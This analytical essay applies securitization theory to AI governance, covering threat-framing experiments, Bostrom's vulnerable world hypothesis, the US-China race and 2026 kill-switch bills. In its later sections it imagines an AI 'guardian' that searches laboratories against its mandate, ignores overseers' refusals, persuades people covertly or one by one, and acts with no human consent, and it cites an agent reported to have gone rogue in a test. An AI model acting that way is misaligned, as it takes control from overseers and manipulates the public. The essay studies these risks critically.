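The political scientist Thierry Balzacq proposed the most influential fix in a 2005 article, *The Three Faces of Securitization*. He thought theorists had to choose between the two accounts, and he chose acceptance, treating securitization as a kind of persuasion that depends on audience, context and power. A speaker has to fit the claim to what listeners already feel and have lived through. Timing also matters. A warning that hijackers might fly airliners into buildings would have sounded very different on 10 September 2001 than it would have two days later. Speakers also have unequal power, since a defence minister has intelligence reports and television time that her critics lack.

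Balzacq also distinguished two kinds of support, moral and formal. *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (Roe, 2008) built on this distinction to explain Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Roe divides securitization into a stage of identification, when people come to see an issue as a security matter, and a stage of mobilization, when someone authorizes extraordinary means. The general public can give moral support at the first stage, but Roe thinks parliament's formal support at the second is more crucial. The two audiences answer different questions, and a person could easily believe that Saddam Hussein was dangerous and still oppose an invasion. Perhaps a million people marched through London against the war in February 2003, but the House of Commons approved it a month later by 412 votes to 149.

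A British prime minister, however, can legally send troops to war without asking parliament, and Tony Blair held the 2003 vote because he judged that he could not politically do without it. *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, an article by Ori Wertman and Christian Kaunert for the Israeli research institute INSS, distinguishes legal audiences, whose consent a state's rules require, from political audiences, which matter because the securitizing actor, or the audience itself, believes that they do. The Commons gave formal support in Roe's sense, but it was a political audience in Wertman and Kaunert's. A political audience constrains the actor less than a legal one, because the actor may change its mind about needing the audience's support.

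Mark Salter, who studies airports and borders, compared securitizing moves to theatre. He described popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own conventions about who may speak and what counts as a good argument. A story about one terrorist may frighten a minister's television audience, but it will not convince a panel of statisticians. Salter's example of a failed move is Total Information Awareness, a plan by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to search commercial and government records for signs of terrorist plots. According to INSS's account of his analysis, the plan had the support of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld (the elite setting), DARPA itself (technocratic) and a review committee (scientific). It failed in 2003 because the Senate, which Salter counts as the popular setting, rejected it.

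That case fits Roe's account equally well. Senators listen to voters, but they also vote on budgets, and the plan may have failed because the body that funded it refused rather than because it was unpopular. The refusal did not end the whole programme, since parts of it continued under other names in the classified budget. INSS objects more generally that the number of possible settings has no limit, and that Salter does not explain why an actor must win over one audience and can ignore another. The distinction between legal and political audiences answers this objection for legal audiences, because anyone can look up the law. It is less helpful for political audiences, because a researcher has to find out whom the actor thought it needed.

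### Audiences without elections

The problem looks worse in a dictatorship, where a ruler who can use force has no obvious reason to persuade anybody. *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation* (Vuori, 2008) extended the theory to such states. *How to Do Security with Words* (Vuori, 2011) examined four episodes in China, from the start of the Cultural Revolution in 1966 to the campaign that began in 1999 against the spiritual movement Falun Gong.

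He argues that no government rules by force alone. Even the worst despot needs some key figures to view him favourably and people to carry out his orders. Dictatorships also have rules, though not democratic ones, and a claim about survival can release leaders from ordinary morality or from the pretence that the leadership never makes mistakes. This helps explain why the Chinese Communist Party declared martial law in parts of Beijing in 1989 before sending in the army, even though it could have done so without any legal formality.

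Vuori finds that leaders use threat claims for five purposes: to put an issue on the agenda, justify a planned action, deter someone, control their own population, and justify a past action. The audience changes with the purpose. On 9 June 1989, days after the army had killed protesters in Beijing, Deng Xiaoping addressed the commanders of the martial law troops. He no longer needed permission, but he needed officers who believed they had acted rightly and would do it again. Vuori separates the claims made inside the party during the Falun Gong campaign from those made to the public, much as Salter would.

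It is hard to tell when such an audience has accepted a claim. Polls and elections are of little use where people cannot answer freely. Vuori looks for refusal in riots, palace coups, revolts within the elite and deliberate non-participation. He accepts that apathy can amount to legitimacy, but treats active passivity, such as quietly failing to carry out an instruction, as resistance. Outside observers may be unable to tell apathy from this kind of resistance for years.

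### Testing whether threat language works

All of these accounts assume that telling people their survival is at stake makes them readier to accept exceptional measures. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same danger. In *An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson (2017) urged their colleagues to do so, arguing that experiments could help explain when securitizing moves succeed or fail. Few have followed their proposal. In a later textbook chapter, they still counted only a handful of projects that used quantitative methods on securitizing moves.

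A good test would hold the facts constant, vary only whether a speaker presents them as a matter of survival, and then record whether participants accept a measure that breaks a rule. Most available experiments do only part of this.

For *How Does a Security Frame Affect Support for Refugee Protection* (2021), Schnyder recruited adults in France and Germany in the summer of 2019 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. She randomly assigned 39 people to read a paragraph warning that governments often cannot tell refugees from terrorists, and another 46 to read nothing. Both groups then answered questions about protecting refugees, and Schnyder found no overall effect of the warning. She suggests that four years of living alongside refugees may have made it less persuasive.

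The result is weak evidence against securitization theory. With groups of this size, a study has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which would be a large effect for one paragraph. The paragraph also began by defining refugees as people who had fled war or extreme violence, which may have aroused sympathy before participants read the warning. It never mentioned national survival, and the questions concerned support for refugees, so the experiment tested a security frame rather than a full securitizing move. An earlier experiment by Gallya Lahav and Marie Courtemanche suggests that an average effect can also mislead. According to Baele and Thomson's summary, the effect of presenting migrants as a threat depended on the listener's ideology, and large parts of the population did not accept the claim.

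The pandemic let researchers study people who had a real danger in mind. Early in 2020, several studies found that frightened people were more willing to tolerate violations of liberal-democratic norms. Anghel and Schulte-Cloos (2021), in *COVID-19 related anxieties do not decrease support for liberal democracy*, tested whether this effect lasted beyond the peak. They ran their experiment in Hungary and Romania, where they thought such an effect was most likely to appear. Reminding people of their fears about the virus did not reduce their support for liberal democracy.

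Other experiments suggest that the messenger matters. In the United States and Britain, during the first wave of the pandemic, respondents generally resisted measures such as postponing elections and banning protests. Their support rose when their own party or an expert they trusted endorsed the measures. In Italy, a representative sample of 1,000 people rated measures against imaginary crises, and political trust again affected their ratings. Four American experiments on terrorism, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters, with 9,110 participants in total, found that new information moved opinions in the expected direction, but only slightly.

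These results favour Balzacq over the idea that the right words are enough to win acceptance. Fear and threat language seem to have modest effects that fade or vary, while trust in the speaker matters more consistently. But securitization happens to a community, and none of these experiments reproduces that. A participant answers alone, usually after reading one text, with no opposition leader to reply and no neighbours to watch. During a pandemic, even the control group has been hearing threat claims for weeks, which would hide part of any effect. French voters might well have told a researcher in February 2020 that postponing an election was unacceptable, yet most of them put up with it when their government postponed one in March.

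### Whom a guardian would have to convince

Suppose the guardian that screens DNA orders has a mandate that forbids searching laboratories without a warrant. It concludes that someone is preparing an engineered plague, that getting warrants would take too long, and that it needs to search forty laboratories tonight. This counts as securitization in the 1998 sense only if somebody agrees to it.

The guardian's overseers are the obvious candidates. They are a legal audience because whoever wrote the mandate named them, and they would meet the guardian in what Salter calls the technocratic and scientific settings, where decisions are supposed to depend on evidence. Yet most of their evidence would come from the guardian. If its first ninety-nine requests had been sound, they might approve the hundredth with little scrutiny.

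Governments could supply Roe's formal support, since they control the police and make the rules on searches. A guardian of humanity would have to seek that support from nearly two hundred governments. If thirty of the laboratories were in countries that agreed and ten in countries that refused, the theory has no way to combine those answers into one. The general public could give moral support, but most people would lose nothing if somebody else's laboratory were searched. The biologists whose laboratories the guardian wants to search are a small part of that public, and they would have the strongest reasons to object.

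Other AI systems might matter more than any of these people. A guardian would probably work through systems that run databases, open locks or direct robots, much as a dictator works through officers. Floyd points out that even a securitizing actor who explains nothing to the public must give orders, and that an order to do one thing to deal with another contains a justification. Officers sometimes find that justification inadequate. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it into Beijing. An AI system could also refuse if its builders had given it standards of its own. A copy of the guardian would probably share the guardian's judgement, including any error, so its agreement would not be an independent check.

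Vuori's despots and Blair's vote suggest that, as a rule of thumb, the audience that counts is whoever the actor needs. A guardian that depends on human police would therefore have to persuade the police, among others, while one that depends on nobody may not have to persuade anyone.

### Winning the argument

A guardian that did need acceptance might be very good at getting it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more telling because people gave money instead of just answering a survey question.

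So if a guardian argued for its searches in public, its human opponents would probably lose the debate whether or not the plague was real. Acceptance would then be weaker evidence of the claim's quality than it is now. This conclusion is tentative because giving to charity is a small, limited act, and people may be more careful about releasing a powerful system from its rules. The experiments on crisis measures also suggest that trust in the speaker matters, so a guardian that people distrusted might fail even if it argued brilliantly.

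A guardian could also try to prepare opinion quietly, for instance by slipping worries about biology into everyday conversations long before it asked for anything. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a similar method in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade.

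This result is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that a guardian could manufacture consent unnoticed. A guardian would be far more likely to win acceptance of a threat claim by making it openly, and people who know that someone is trying to persuade them can at least look for the other side. But the result may not fully apply to a guardian's threat claims. People can check an argument about economic policy against their own experience of prices and wages, but almost nobody has independent knowledge of a secret plague laboratory. A guardian might also control search results and news summaries, not just a chatbot, so people would see little that contradicted the version of events it quietly spread.

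Open persuasion by an AI would also differ from the open speeches that securitization theorists usually study. When Macron declared war on the virus, everyone in France heard the same words, and the opposition, the Senate and the newspapers could all respond to them. A guardian could hold millions of separate conversations at once, applying Balzacq's advice to fit the claim to the audience to each person individually. It could tell a parent about sick children, a farmer about crops and a libertarian about the harsher controls that would follow an attack. Each conversation might be open to the person in it, but there would be no common text to criticize, and people might accept the same searches because of different threats. The 1998 book did not need to address whether an audience can accept a shared claim that it has never heard.

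### When nobody can refuse

The hardest case for the theory is a guardian that does not need anyone to accept its claim. Such a guardian could search the forty laboratories through their cameras and networked instruments, without help from any person or independent machine.

Many people would call this coercion rather than securitization, and Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde give them good grounds. In their 1998 book, they concede that acceptance need not come from a free and equal discussion, since every political order rests partly on force. But they add that nobody can securitize an issue purely by imposition, so there is always some need to argue. A claim of threat works by persuading others to release the actor from a rule, and a guardian that can ignore the rule anyway doesn't need to be released. Vuori reaches a similar classification by separating perceiving a threat, claiming one publicly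 and acting against it. He notes that the three can occur in any of eight combinations. A guardian that sincerely perceives a plot and acts against it without a word belongs under security without securitization. According to Vuori, human rulers who do this risk losing trust and popular support, but that risk matters only to rulers who need support.

The opposite view is that the theory never required a consenting audience. Wæver did not include one in 1995, and Floyd argues that the requirement should be dropped. In her version, securitization is complete when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, the actor or someone under its instructions then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the threat. She treats the opening claim as a warning to an aggressor, a promise to protect the referent object, or both, and the audience is whoever the claim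 is addressed to.

Floyd argues that the audience's acceptance cannot be part of the definition of securitization, because it sometimes matters and sometimes does not. An aggressor who heeds a warning removes the need to act, so in that case acceptance prevents securitization. People who are promised protection may reply that they are safe, or that they do not want this particular protector. If the actor goes ahead anyway, Floyd calls it paternalism but still counts it as securitization. Her example is the American invasion of Iraq. The philosopher Jeff McMahan found no evidence that ordinary Iraqis had wanted it.

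Floyd's version has an advantage for studying guardians because it does not require the audience's consent. If it did, the theory would exclude a guardian that announced a plague, heard everyone object and searched the laboratories anyway, just when its threat claim had the gravest consequences. But even Floyd's version, which requires the least of the audience, still requires the guardian to address someone. A guardian that never tells anyone about the threat, like Tegmark's protector god, gives no warning, promise or justification. It would qualify only if it gave reasons to others who carried out its orders, which a guardian acting alone does not do.

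The consent requirement seems the better choice for this subject because it distinguishes powers that people granted from powers they could not withhold. But acceptance should count only if a refusal would have stopped the guardian. If the guardian asks its overseers for permission and they agree, but it would have gone ahead anyway, their acceptance had no effect, even though the sequence of move, acceptance and measure looks complete. By this standard, governments that founded the guardian after accepting a claim about humanity's survival took part in a securitization, provided they could have declined. People born later, under a guardian that no one can overrule, would have had no such choice.

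This standard would be difficult to apply. Nobody can see what a guardian would do after a refusal until somebody refuses, and overseers who think a plague may be coming will not want to experiment. They could refuse some unimportant requests and watch whether the guardian complies, but a guardian that respected a hundred such refusals might still ignore one that it believed would lead to millions of deaths.

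## Humanity as the thing to be saved, and AI as the threat

Governments would create a guardian only if they accepted that humanity as a whole was in danger, and the Copenhagen School long doubted that claims on this scale could succeed. In its view, most securitization happens at the middle level of world politics, among states, nations and similar communities. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) gave two reasons: communities of this size can easily present each other as threats, and claims about anything larger struggle to find an audience. Humanity has no shared parliament or news broadcast through which a leader could address it as a president addresses a nation.

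### Security on a larger scale

The Cold War was an awkward case for this view. American and Soviet leaders claimed to defend whole ways of life, and governments on every continent presented their own quarrels as part of the conflict. Buzan and Wæver called it a macrosecuritization, which has a referent object larger than a state and also groups and ranks smaller securitizations. A Latin American general who faced a peasant revolt in the 1960s could present fighting it as part of defending the free world, and the United States might then send him weapons.

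Macrosecuritizations differ in the universal claim behind them, and Buzan and Wæver distinguished four kinds:

- an ideology that offers everyone a better life, such as liberalism or communism
- one group's claim to rule all the others, as in European imperialism
- the defence of the international order, for example against terrorism
- a physical danger to everyone, such as nuclear war or climate change

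Only a physical danger to everyone makes the whole of humanity the referent object, and this changes the audience's position. When the United States asked the UN Security Council in early 2003 to treat Iraq as an urgent threat, France and Germany refused, and nobody could accuse them of betraying America because they were outsiders. A claim about humanity has no outsiders. Governments and citizens can still reject it, but a speaker can then accuse them of endangering everyone, themselves included, and they have no larger community to appeal to. They also lose a way of checking whether the measures were necessary. People who doubted the French lockdown could compare France with Sweden, but a measure that covers the whole planet leaves no country without it for comparison.

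Humanity also lacks an obvious enemy. Carl Schmitt wrote in *The Concept of the Political* that humanity cannot wage war because it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet", and he suspected that a state fighting in humanity's name wants to deny that its opponents are fully human. Climate change fits his remark because it has no intentions and so is not an enemy. A hostile AI, however, would be a nonhuman enemy on this planet. It might pursue aims of its own, which makes it a better match for Wæver's contest of wills than any earlier danger to the species. AI may therefore be easier to securitize on humanity's behalf than the climate has been.

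### Why great powers fail to act

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, wanted governments to make more claims of this kind about "anthropogenic existential threats", dangers created by humans that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. He reasoned that these dangers are security matters because security means protecting the survival of something. He thought the existing frameworks of human security and national security could not handle them, because the first is about individuals and the second is about the state. He also warned that national security could worsen dangers to humanity, as when a government that fears a rival builds more of the weapons that endanger everyone.

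Sears's alternative, existential security, takes humankind as the referent object. He named states and global institutions as the main actors, included mutual restraint and resilience among the means of protection, and set a timeframe of generations. That timeframe is hard to reconcile with the idea of an emergency, because exceptional measures that last for generations are hard to distinguish from a permanent constitutional order. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, has since applied the framework to nuclear weapons, treating humanity as "a single group worthy of collective survival".

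In his 2023 doctoral dissertation, Sears studied ten cases to explain why great powers act on some threats to humanity and not on others. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) lists nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the cases where the powers agreed that extraordinary action was needed. They reached no such agreement on international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss or AI. Sears concluded that these failures had much the same cause. Someone presented a danger as a threat to humanity, someone else presented it as a matter of national survival, and the national claim prevailed.

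The first attempt to control atomic energy shows how this happens. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told a new UN commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would control every dangerous use of atomic energy and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Neither government would accept being the weaker party during the transition. American forces exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, while the talks continued, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

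Sears's explanation is plausible for this case, but he examined only ten, and some are hard to classify. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 should count as a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also points to a possible success that Sears left out, the superpowers' limits on missile defences. Sears counted the ozone hole as at least a partial success, but governments dealt with it through the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an ordinary treaty with timetables and exemptions, so the case may be better evidence for normal politics than for macrosecuritization.

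Sears also defined macrosecuritization failure partly by its result, so a warning has failed if states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger. The Copenhagen School separates acceptance of a claim from whether the response works, with good reason, since governments could sincerely accept a threat and choose a useless remedy. Rivalry between great powers might also explain both the national security claims and the lack of cooperation, in which case changing the language would not help much. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer another explanation, based on the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They argue that policymakers who work within a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, seeing them as permanent conditions that do not call for emergency action.

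### Who speaks for humanity

Even if the great powers agreed to act for humanity, somebody would still have to decide what humanity needed. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, replied to Sears that his framework is itself a securitizing move, and that it gives power to whoever makes it. They argue that whoever can define humanity as an object to govern, and choose the means of securing it, takes the place of Schmitt's sovereign. They fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", with a global security elite working through the existing hierarchies between states.

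Their argument begins with the referent object, humanity. Colonial powers used the word to exclude people they classed as savages and grouped with nature. Even a definition that includes everyone hides large differences. Some countries have produced most of the dangers and others are more exposed to them, so people who share an interest in survival can still disagree about who should give up what. Sears had similar doubts about his own work. Belfield reports that in 2020, after reading an article on race and visions of apocalypse, Sears wrote that he had been "papering-over difference" to create humanity, and asked who defines it "and for what ends".

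Hobson and Corry also object that scholars of existential risk blur Corry's distinction between threats and risks. If governments combine the urgency of a threat with the breadth of a risk, the result is what Hobson and Corry call a politics of total "risk-security", which could extend to everything. The grammar of security also developed within sovereign states, with their armies and official secrets, so applying it to the planet may implicitly assume something like a world state.

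This reply shows that claims made on humanity's behalf can serve the people who make them, but not that they must. Hobson and Corry leave open whether existential security would bring necessary collective measures or wear away normal politics. The atomic case supports both sides, since the Soviet delegates reasonably suspected that Baruch's plan was a way to preserve an American monopoly, and the arms race that followed endangered everyone. Hobson and Corry do establish that agreeing on the danger does little to settle who should control the response.

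### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom argues from danger to control more directly than Sears did. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mainly through luck. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but physicists could not have known that in advance. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

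The hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or to restrain its most powerful states.
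- People's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Ordinary policing would not be enough to prevent an attack with Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb. If one person in ten million wanted to use it, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 such people, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom's definition of devastation also includes events well short of extinction. It covers anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

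He considers four responses. Governments could restrict dangerous technologies or try to reduce the number of people with destructive motives. He thinks both would help but doubts that either could be complete enough. That leaves extremely effective preventive policing, for dangers that individuals can cause, and effective global governance, for dangers that states cause. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone.

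Bostrom claimed only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. He wrote that the reason for wanting surveillance and global governance is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and that other considerations might outweigh that reason. A surveillance system could protect a despot, and a world government could become a tyranny that nobody could escape, which he also counted as a catastrophe. The names in his example, such as "freedom tags" and "patriot monitoring stations", suggest that he wanted readers to feel uneasy.

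Bostrom's critics think the caveats do not go far enough. Hobson and Corry call the hypothesis the most dramatic sign yet of where an uncritical embrace of security leads. They draw on the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who objected that Bostrom recommends exceptional measures against conditions that merely make a threat possible, and such measures would have no natural end.

The argument also depends on how likely global surveillance is to prevent a devastation that milder measures would not, compared with how likely it is to end in lasting tyranny. Bostrom leaves this comparison open, and nobody has good figures for either chance. There is some historical evidence about the abuse of police powers, but none about technologies that don't exist. That seems a reason to start with reversible measures that work against particular dangers, such as controls on enriched uranium or the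 screening of DNA orders. Supporters of the hypothesis can answer that a black ball might leave no time to build anything stronger, so the world would need the surveillance system before it had any proof of the threat.

### How officials and scientists describe AI

Many people now suspect that AI is such a technology. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as a macrosecuritization that uses the language of threat. In the 25 American texts they studied, most scientific and technical groups took humanity as the referent object, while government bodies usually spoke of the nation. Not all the scientists asked for exceptional measures. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings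 between researchers, warned of existential risks to humanity but proposed handling them through research and international governance.

Government bodies also differed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. They tagged passages by theme and calculated each theme's share of a document's tags. Regulation made up 20.3 per cent of the tags in the order and 3.3 per cent in the commission's report. Militarization made up 1.6 and 10.7 per cent, respectively. The report also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, and that the president's party may matter too, though they call their evidence on parties inconclusive.

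The choice of documents probably accounts for part of this contrast. A commission on national security will write about armies, whatever its members think of AI. The study also covers only the United States and takes its news articles mostly from CNN and *The New York Times*. It is better evidence that both kinds of language exist than of how common they are.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked at the United States, the European Union and China, using official policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To see which terms belonged together, they used a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information. If p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and p(x,y) is the share that contains both, the score is

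log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −log p(x,y)

A score of 0 means that the terms meet as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they never appear apart.

In the EU texts, "safety" was closest to "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts, it was closest to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, where *anquan* means both safety and security, the closest term was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers use the same words for different things. In their account, AI is a product to certify in the EU, an engineering system to tune in the United States, and a part of social infrastructure to keep stable in China. If they are right, an agreement on "AI safety" could obscure that its signatories mean to control different things.

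The evidence for this is uneven. In the American texts, "robustness" appears in exactly 15 overlapping windows, the number that a single occurrence produces, so the main American result seems to rest on one use of the word. The European result is much firmer, with "health" in 975 windows, although "health and safety" is a stock phrase in product law. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do. They also assume from the start that all three powers have securitized AI, but much of what they find, such as certification and filing rules, looks like normal politics. "Humanity" is not among the most central terms for any of the three. That fits Sears's view that states prefer to protect themselves, and it means a guardian of humanity has no obvious sponsor.

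### The race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who runs an AI investment firm, made the best-known case for treating AI as a matter of national survival. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, that the United States had to build it before China, and that the government would end up running the effort as a secret national project. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China also recommended a national AI programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

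Some AI safety researchers used Sears's findings to criticize the essay. They counted 31 mentions of "national security" in it and six of "humanity", and argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to describe. They said a government that believes its survival depends on winning will not pause for safety, even if it is ahead. The Manhattan Project did not stop when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned for that reason. The critics also saw a danger of war. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might defeat even a nuclear deterrent, and a nuclear power that believed its rival could do this would have a reason to attack the rival's data centres first.

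Aschenbrenner's defenders answered that he wants a lead for the sake of safety, because a country a year or two ahead can spend six months making sure its system is under control, while one two months ahead cannot. They also thought that he sincerely regards China as a great danger, and that defence officials might be the only people able to persuade a government that had no interest in AI safety. Others complained that the critics had not shown how to get rival powers to treat AI as a shared threat.

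Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take a position between the two, arguing that a measure can protect everyone even when a government adopts it for selfish reasons. If the United States makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. The United States gave up its biological weapons for national security reasons before states negotiated the convention that banned them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the result depends on whether a government puts first the danger of losing control of AI, which gives it something in common with its rivals, or the danger of losing the race, which does not.

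The two sides disagree about whether a leader in such a race would use its lead to slow down. The Manhattan Project suggests it would not, though that is only one case, and the bomb, unlike AI, posed no risk of escaping the laboratory that built it. On balance, the critics' argument is stronger, because Aschenbrenner's plan requires officials who believe the nation's survival depends on speed to give up that belief at the right moment.

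### Emergency powers over AI in 2026

American presidents had applied national security powers to AI before Aschenbrenner wrote. In August 2023 President Biden declared a national emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies, including AI, and used it to restrict American investment in China. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard this reporting rule as normal politics, since drug makers and airlines face similar ones. But the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

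In 2026 legislators began to describe the AI itself as the danger. In July, OpenAI said that one of its AI agents had gone rogue during a security test and set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would also have to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or stop them.

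Five rival proposals followed, none of which had become law by late November. Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) compare three of them, all bills in Congress, in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* covers the other two, both plans from November.

| Proposal | Who would hold the power | What would justify using it |
|---|---|---|
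| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Department of Homeland Security | A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend |
| Senate bill by John Kennedy, blocked in September | Private companies | An emergency |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Department of Commerce and independent auditors | Nothing special, since the oversight is continuous |
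| SAFE AI Act outline (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Federal government | A "serious and immediate danger" |
| Recommendations to California | State government | An emergency |

The California plan would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, whom House Democrats had just chosen as caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers he proposed before new members took their seats in January.

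Lieu called his bill "urgent, common sense legislation", and he could point to an actual incident, the Hugging Face hack. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, argues that abstract threat claims meet little resistance because people have no direct experience that contradicts them. The hack suggests that a concrete event helps too, as the Copenhagen School would expect. It was nowhere near an existential threat, but the bill requires only harm to human life or the economy. A claim about extinction may put an issue on the agenda, but the resulting power applies to much smaller dangers.

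That worries opponents of emergency powers, several of them connected with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophic AI could get officials used to invoking such powers before any emergency has happened. The legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue more broadly that many powers American law reserves for extraordinary circumstances have become "near-blank checks" that presidents use at will (chapter summarized in Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). Their examples include the law behind Biden's 2023 declaration.

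Supporters of regulation also have doubts. Fidler and Kristoffersen welcome the attention from Congress but warn that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard choices. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act do not want AI governance "buried inside the national security apparatus", which is close to an argument for normal politics in Wæver's sense. Bureau of AI points out that terms like "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are not measurable standards, so whoever holds the power would have to use judgement to interpret them under pressure.

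The case for some emergency power is still strong. An AI system could keep breaking into other companies' computers while a hearing was being arranged, and an order to switch off a model is narrow and easy to reverse compared with a lockdown. A legislature that debates such a power in advance is also practising normal politics, even if the later use of the power is exceptional. Much depends on details such as how long an order lasts and who can extend it. The French parliament insisted on such details in 2020, but these summaries leave them vague.

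### An AI to guard against AI

All these proposals leave the decision with people. Someone who takes the danger more seriously might conclude that people are not up to it, and the reasoning would go roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone or take control from everyone.
2. Many groups will eventually be able to build one, and a single failure could be final.
3. Human inspectors cannot watch them all, and could not understand or react to such a system quickly enough.
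4. Only another AI could, so humanity should build one and give it the power to act.

In Bostrom's panopticon, AI software already watches everyone, and human officers only handle the alarms. If the officers are too slow, the obvious way to speed up the system is to remove them.

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument that the first people to build a powerful AI they could control would have to use it for a "pivotal act" that stopped anyone else from building a deadly one. His deliberately crude illustration was destroying the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI systems run on. The justification is the same as for a guardian, although a pivotal act could happen once rather than require a continuing watch. The following year Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from the same fear, calling in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to the training of large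 AI systems and saying that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.

The claim that AI threatens humanity therefore supports a ban at least as well as it supports a guardian. People choose between the two according to whether they think governments could enforce a ban. Enforcement would be easier than the third step of the argument suggests as long as the most capable systems need huge data centres full of specialized chips, because inspectors can find such buildings. If a dangerous system could run on a few ordinary computers, a ban would be much harder to police and the case for a guardian would be stronger. Even then, an AI that detects dangerous projects would not need the power to stop them.

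The larger difficulty is that the guardian would itself be an example of the threat. Anyone who believes a sufficiently capable AI could take control from everyone has reason to fear this one, which would start with worldwide surveillance and permission to use force. A defender could reply that one system, built slowly and tested by the best people available, is safer than hundreds built in a hurry. That reply is somewhat persuasive if the builders have time to test the system. But they would not have that time in a race like the one Aschenbrenner describes, and nobody would be able to correct a mistake in the only guardian.

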